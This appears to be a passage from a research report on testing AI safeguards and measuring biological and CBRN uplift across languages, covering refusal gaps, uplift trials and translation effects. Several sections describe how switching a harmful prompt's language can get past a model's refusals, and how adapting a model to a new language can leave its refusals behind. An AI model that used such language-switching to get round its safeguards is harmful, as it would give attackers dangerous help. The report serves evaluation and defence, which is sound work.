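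Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.3 in Swahili, γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5, the total falls from 2 to 1 and the chance of a safe answer falls to 73%. Half of the drop in the total comes from τ, which is specific to that one prompt, so the researchers should check the prompt's translation before attributing that half to the model.

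English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so it is fairer to count by model, which gives six of 16. English was least safe in every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. The Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Since every model received the same prompts, these differences probably have a lot to do with how each company trains its models.

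Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although native speakers found noticeable faults in 11% of the 945 translated prompts they checked. In one Bengali prompt, a question about stealing a car had become one about warming it up, and the grader marked more than half of the answers as unsafe. In 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with unusually high τ, the native speakers found cultural mismatches that transcreation might fix, such as references to the FBI or American Social Security numbers.

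Zhang's team also found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, giving a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. Asking each question only once can therefore give misleading results. The institutes in the Singapore exercise based their results on a single run per language, so the small gaps they found may be partly due to chance.

### Refusal, ability and wording

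A low harm score in Korean could mean that the model refuses better in Korean, that it is less able to help in Korean, or that the test's prompts work less well in translation. Only better refusal is a safeguard, because the other two limits disappear when the model gets better at Korean and someone writes better prompts.

The difference remained when the requests were plain, so closed models probably do refuse more in Korean, although part of the difference is general caution. Similarly, Zhang's team read 300 pairs of prompts and answers and confirmed that the models that did worst in English in the Stanford study gave detailed help in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language.

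Weaker ability is harder to rule out. The Stanford team checked whether the Grok models had failed to understand the low-resource languages, and found signs of this in only 2.2% of the answers it examined. But the check caught only obvious failures, such as irrelevant replies, and would have missed a fluent answer that was vague or wrong. Moskvina's puzzles showed that models can write well in a language they understand poorly. In the Korean test, even when models answered, their answers contained less harmful information, as one would expect if the models were less capable in Korean.

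Weak Korean is unlikely to fully explain why the models' answers were less harmful in Korean. The Korean companies built their models to work well in Korean, yet switching to Korean made those models' answers less harmful by about as much as it did other models'. The length of the answers is less informative. Korean answers had fewer than half as many characters as English ones, but Korean writes a whole syllable as one character. They were longer in tokens, but tokenizers often split Korean text into more pieces.

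Researchers could separate these causes with two tests. In the first, Korean specialists would write prompts in Korean, and others would translate them into English. If the English versions then scored lower, the language in which the prompts were first written would explain much of the result. In the second, translators would put all the answers into one language, and experts would grade them for accuracy without knowing which had been Korean. None of these studies tested whether the answers would work in practice, or whether they would help anyone more than a web search.

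An average can also hide prompts for which changing the language weakened the safeguards. Lee's team examined 1,048 cases in which the same model answered a prompt in one language and refused it in the other. In 711 it answered in English and refused in Korean, but in 336 it did the reverse. A person who knows both languages, or has translation software, can try the prompt in each. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that tests of deliberate attacks cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, including languages in which a product has few customers.

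Weaker safeguards and weaker ability in a language can also offset each other in a test score. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests in English, and those answers contain on average 60% of the harmful information that graders look for. Its score is 0.20 × 60, or 12. If it answers 30% of the requests in another language, but those answers contain on average only 40% of the information, its score is again 12. A test that reported only this score would show no difference between the languages, even though the model refuses less often in the second.

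If the model's ability in that language later rises to the English level and its refusals stay the same, the score rises to 18. This could happen if the developer releases a new version, or if someone adapts the model to be much better at Burmese without also training it to refuse harmful requests in Burmese.

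## Uplift trials that recruit English speakers

Tests of safeguards measure which requests a model will answer, but not whether the answers help anyone. Uplift trials measure that help by comparing people who have a model with people who have only their usual tools. Three such trials from 2026 found effects ranging from no clear benefit in a laboratory to more than three times as many correct answers on computer-based tasks. One trial required participants to be proficient in English, and the other two don't report which languages their participants spoke. The trials therefore can't show how much a model helps people who work in other languages. Those people may gain more than English speakers, but free translation software probably removes much of the difference.

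### Laboratory work in Boston

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of beginners in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people from the Boston area in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Righetti, whose estimate of the danger from lone attackers depends on this kind of evidence, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

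For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they made doesn't cause disease. The organizers gave them goals but no instructions. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

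Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). A difference of one person is weak evidence either way. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Models seemed to help more with some of the individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of people could do a task without a model, between 7.4% and 26.2% could do it with one. The results therefore make a very large effect unlikely, but they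 can't rule out a moderate benefit or a slight drop in success.

Participants needed "sufficient English proficiency to follow written technical and safety protocols." The rule was sensible in a laboratory where a misread warning could hurt someone, but it excluded people who would have struggled with an English manual and whom a translator might help. The paper reports participants' age, sex, ethnicity and education but not their first language. Boston has many foreign students, so some participants probably grew up speaking another language. The team recorded chats and searches, so it could still check whether any of these participants wrote to the models in their first language.

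The design also left out most of the help that an intermediary could give. The organizers blocked email, messaging and chatrooms so participants couldn't ask anyone else for help. They gave everyone a four-hour course on using language models before dividing them into groups. The course served much the same purpose as the Chinese guides to ChatGPT, but because both groups took it, the trial can't measure its effect.

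### Biology on a computer

Models made a much bigger difference to tasks people could do at a desk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, used questions and programming tasks from eight biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use either several leading models from the first half of 2025 or web search with AI features turned off.

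Ten of the participants had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Each of them answered dozens of questions, sometimes with access to models and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with models or without.

The study describes people with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but this number is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. People without models were right about 5% of the time, which gives odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, which is 18%. The study's own adjusted figure is just over 17%. So people with models were right roughly three and a half times as often as people without them, but were still wrong more than 80% of the time.

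They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the beginners had more time, usually up to 90 minutes for a question that experts had to answer in 15 to 30.

Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where people without them scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%. The organizers had given everyone the most important scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants with mostly reading to do instead of searching. If that is right, a good document can replace much of what a model does, and a good translation could do the same for someone who can't read the original. But only about 15 people did this task, and the organizers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

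Models working alone often did better than people using them. On a test of molecular biology, people with models scored 25%, compared with 49% for models alone. A guide on when to trust a model's answer could therefore help readers a good deal, in any language. One reason to doubt this is that participants in the Boston trial who used models more were not clearly more likely to grow cells successfully.

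The biology study doesn't report participants' languages. Of the ten people without a technical background, one had a degree in English, another in English literature and a third in creative writing and journalism, so at least these three probably didn't need an English translator.

### Attack plans graded by experts

Amazon ran the largest of the three trials, to decide whether an unreleased model needed more safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports 527 usable participants, although the group sizes in its results add up to 531. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Most participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had no degree in the subject. They wrote plans for an imaginary attack or, in the nuclear case, for smuggling material,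 and experts judged how likely the plans were to work.

The researchers divided participants into three groups. One planned with only the internet, and another had the model from the start. The third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. The experts didn't know which plans the model had helped with. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

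Only the radiological plans improved that much. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limit. Nobody carried out any part of a plan, so the scores show what experts thought would happen.

Gupta and colleagues don't mention language. Their sign-up survey asked about citizenship, age, military and other affiliations, coursework and experience with language models. The entry rules counted Advanced Placement classes, university-level courses offered mostly by American high schools, which suggests the organizers expected mainly American applicants.

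Language could affect a trial like this even if the model added no scientific knowledge. Someone with weak English might know a necessary step but describe it badly, and lose points for completeness. A model could then raise the score by improving the writing. Organizers could separate the two effects by letting people write in their own language and having experts grade the plans in that language.

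### The argument from worse alternatives

A 2024 essay in TIME argued that English-only tests overlook people whom a model helps unusually much. It cited studies by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and summarized them as finding that models were no better than search engines for someone planning a biological attack. But this testing was almost entirely in English, while most Western efforts against armed groups take place where few people speak English as a first language.

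Someone who reads only Pashto has different alternatives. They can use a search engine, which works poorly in Pashto and mostly finds what people have published in that language. Or they can translate their question into English and the results back into Pashto, and risk losing the meaning. A model lets them skip these steps by answering in Pashto. The essay argues that this answer is a bigger improvement on what the person had before than an English answer is for an English reader. It doesn't claim that the Pashto answer is more dangerous.

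The comparison of alternatives is sensible, but the essay has no measurements to support it. Its conclusion from the two studies is also too strong. According to the summary in Amazon's paper, RAND's study had 15 teams and OpenAI's had 100 participants, and neither found a clearly significant effect. Studies of that size can miss a real benefit, so they don't show that models and search engines are equally useful.

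If a language model and a search engine were equally useful in English, a perfect multilingual model would bring a Pashto speaker only up to the level of an English speaker with a search engine. That could be a large gain for the Pashto speaker, but hundreds of millions of people already have that level of access, so the gain would add less to the world's total danger than it might seem. The essay also assumes that models work as well in any language as in English, which still isn't true of languages with little text.

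Researchers have not yet tested this argument. Gupta and colleagues compare ten earlier studies by subject, size, design, statistics and model, but not by language. No published trial appears to have had participants work in a language other than English. The Frontier Model Forum still listed language-specific baselines as future work in July 2026.

### Uplift in a single language

Defining uplift separately for each language makes the argument easier to check. For a given language, let B be the share of people who succeed at a task with their other tools, and W the share who succeed when they also have a model. The uplift is W − B in percentage points, or W/B as a ratio.

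The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of English speakers can do some laboratory task with their ordinary tools, and 14% can do it with a model. The ratio, 1.4, is close to the Boston trial's pooled estimate. Speakers of L have worse websites and manuals, so only 4% succeed without a model. The model works slightly worse in L than in English, and 12% succeed with it.

| Group (invented numbers) | Without the model | With the model | Uplift in points | Ratio |
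|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 10% | 14% | 4 | 1.4 |
| Speakers of L | 4% | 12% | 8 | 3 |
| Speakers of L who also have free translation software | 9% | 12% | 3 | 1.3 |

In the first two rows, the model raises the number of capable people per 1,000 by 40 among English speakers, to 140, and by 80 among speakers of L, to 120. Speakers of L gain twice as much but are still less capable as a group. A trial that recruited only English speakers would therefore measure the higher success rate but not the larger gain.

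This could affect decisions about releasing a model, because developers' safety rules often depend on the gain. Amazon, for example, counts only what its model adds beyond public tools such as web search. If a company set its limit at five points, the model in the example would pass in English and fail in L. Models work best in English, so an English trial would be the worst case for the final success rate, but not for the gain.

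In the last row, speakers of L have free translation software. They can read English websites and manuals, though with some mistakes, so 9% succeed without the model. With the model, 12% still succeed, so its uplift falls from eight percentage points to three, which is less than the English speakers gain. Five of the original eight points came from access to English text, which people could have had without a chatbot.

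Suppose a volunteer writes a guide that explains the task in L, names equipment sold in local shops and suggests what to ask the model. With the guide and the model, 13.5% succeed. Since 12% would have succeeded with the model alone, the intermediary contributes 1.5 percentage points, or 15 more successes per 1,000 readers.

The guide might have added more if the model hadn't existed. Suppose the guide would have raised success from 9% to 11% among people with only translation software. That gain of two percentage points is larger than the 1.5 points it adds for people who already have the model, because the model can answer some of the same questions. This overlap is consistent with multilingual models gradually making human guides less useful.

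Trials of the size run so far couldn't detect a contribution this small. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' success rates, and the constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the rise from 4% to 12% would take about 180 people per group. Detecting the rise from 9% to 12% would take about 1,600 per group, and detecting the guide's 1.5-point difference would take about 7,700. The Boston trial had 76 or 77 people in each group. If a trial of that size found no effect from a translated guide, that would be almost no evidence about whether the guide helped.

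Organizers could learn more from fewer people by recording how far each person got. In the Boston trial, models had no clear effect on the final result, but more people in the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A guide in L might likewise help many people start a task that few finish.

### How much language holds people back

Translation software raises the baseline more for some languages than for others. For Spanish it may remove nearly all of the disadvantage. For a language with very little text, the software makes more mistakes, so the baseline might stay close to 4%. But a chatbot would probably do badly in that language too, so fewer than 12% would succeed with it.

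Uplift should therefore be largest in languages that new models handle well but older tools handled badly. Swahili is a plausible example, because Claude scored high on an exam translated into Swahili and there are few Swahili websites. If so, a developer that tested only English and the least common languages could miss the biggest gains. The gains would be smaller for Swahili speakers who also read English, as many with scientific training do.

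Translation software also can't identify which document a person needs. A beginner who doesn't know the name of a technique won't find it by translating a vague question. A model can help, but it helps English-speaking beginners in the same way, so the benefit isn't specific to speakers of L.

Translation software is also getting harder to distinguish from AI models. The Boston trial's organizers blocked every tool they knew to be based on a language model, and some translation services now use such models. In the example, the chatbot adds three points if the baseline includes translation, but AI adds all eight if the translation software is itself a language model. A company deciding whether to release another chatbot should use the first number, while someone studying how AI as a whole changes access to dual-use knowledge may want the second.

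English may also matter less for manual skills than for reading a paper, because someone can copy a hand movement from a video without understanding the narration. Both groups in the Boston trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills such as keeping cells free of contamination more easily from a demonstration than from text. The contrast between the trials fits this, since models more than tripled accuracy on written questions and code but had no clear effect on finishing the laboratory work.

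Language still matters when few beginners have the necessary manual skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of beginners understand the instructions and one in ten of those has the skill, so 4% succeed. If a model in their own language raises the share who understand to 80%, then 8% succeed, which is a gain of only four percentage points but twice as many capable people. This assumes that those who newly understand the instructions are as skilled as the others. If people who read English have also spent more time in laboratories, the increase would be smaller.

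Capable groups can usually find someone who reads English, so they probably gain least from a model that works in their own language. But Righetti's estimate concerns lone attackers, and Amazon's chemical, biological and radiological scenarios also involved one person with little money. The objection is much weaker for someone acting alone, who can't share the work with a colleague who reads English and couldn't hire a translator without letting another person see what they were reading.

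Language barriers also affect English speakers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, so English-only tests may understate what a model can find. Northrop's engineers needed a government translation to read Ufimtsev's Russian book on radar. An engineer today could ask a model about the Russian text. A trial that drew its questions only from English sources would miss this kind of uplift, even among English speakers.

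### Running a trial in another language

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed in July 2026 that researchers set uplift baselines using the web searches and reference works available in each language. In the example, this would mean measuring the 4% or 9% instead of assuming everyone starts at 10%. The Forum also wants evidence from studies of people, because a fixed set of questions can't show what someone would have managed without the model.

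One trial could measure every number for L. The organizers could recruit people in Dar es Salaam who read Swahili but little English, and randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would have Swahili websites and reference works. The second would also have translation software and the English web, the third would have all of that and a model, and the fourth would have a local guide as well. The differences between successive groups would show what the translation software, the model and the guide each contributed. The tasks could be harmless ones of similar difficulty.

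A computer-based trial would be the easiest place to start. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with only 57 people, partly because ten of them answered so many questions. They paid participants with technical backgrounds $50 an hour, so even a 13-hour task cost $650 per person. At that rate, wages for fifty people would come to about $32,500. Preparing and grading the tasks in another language would probably cost more than that.

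The organizers would also have to decide whether to leave the models' safeguards on. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of people with models showed no sign of trouble getting past them. That share might be lower in Korean, because some models refuse more often in that language. The Boston trial turned the filters off, which comes closer to measuring the models' full capabilities but may exaggerate how much an ordinary user could get from them.

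Qualified staff are also hard to find. The Forum says the people who design and grade the tests need both native fluency and expertise in the dangerous subject. A biologist who doesn't read Swahili could miss a serious mistake in an answer, and so could a fluent Swahili speaker who doesn't know biology. Few people have both, so the Forum suggests training more of them and working with national AI safety institutes, which can bring local experts together and store sensitive material securely.

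Translating the test risks leaking dangerous information. Some questions may contain details that could help an attacker, and each added language exposes them to more translators, graders and perhaps online translation services. A careless translator could spread those details. American export rules may also prevent foreign experts from seeing some of the material.

Since nobody can test every language thoroughly, the Forum proposes levels of coverage. Developers would fully test a few languages, chosen by factors such as the number of speakers and the presence of likely attackers, run basic tests in others, and set a minimum standard for languages with little text. The Forum also recommends reporting each language separately, along with how often graders disagreed. An average over English and L could easily hide an eight-point gain in L if most participants spoke English.

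The brief doesn't specify which languages should come first, how large a trial should be or when developers should finish. But the Forum helped pay for the Boston trial, so it could plausibly organize a similar one elsewhere. If speakers of several widely used languages gained about as much with translation software as English speakers do, developers could reasonably keep relying mostly on English trials. If those speakers gained twice as much, a model that had passed in English might need stronger safeguards before its release.

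### The New Delhi commitments

Several AI companies promised to do more testing in other languages when they signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at an international summit in India in February 2026. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. It doesn't name Alibaba or Nvidia, whose open-weight models AI Singapore has adapted.

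One of the two commitments is about studying how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity. The other is about testing across languages and cultures. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the testing commitment the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy, but notes that it isn't binding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also describes both commitments as voluntary.

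The commitment on languages seems to be mainly about whether AI is useful. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, India's technology ministry said it was meant to "ensure effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases." A company could meet that aim by checking whether its model gives Marathi-speaking farmers sound crop advice, without measuring how much the model helps a Marathi speaker with a dangerous task or what that person could have done with a search engine and translation software.
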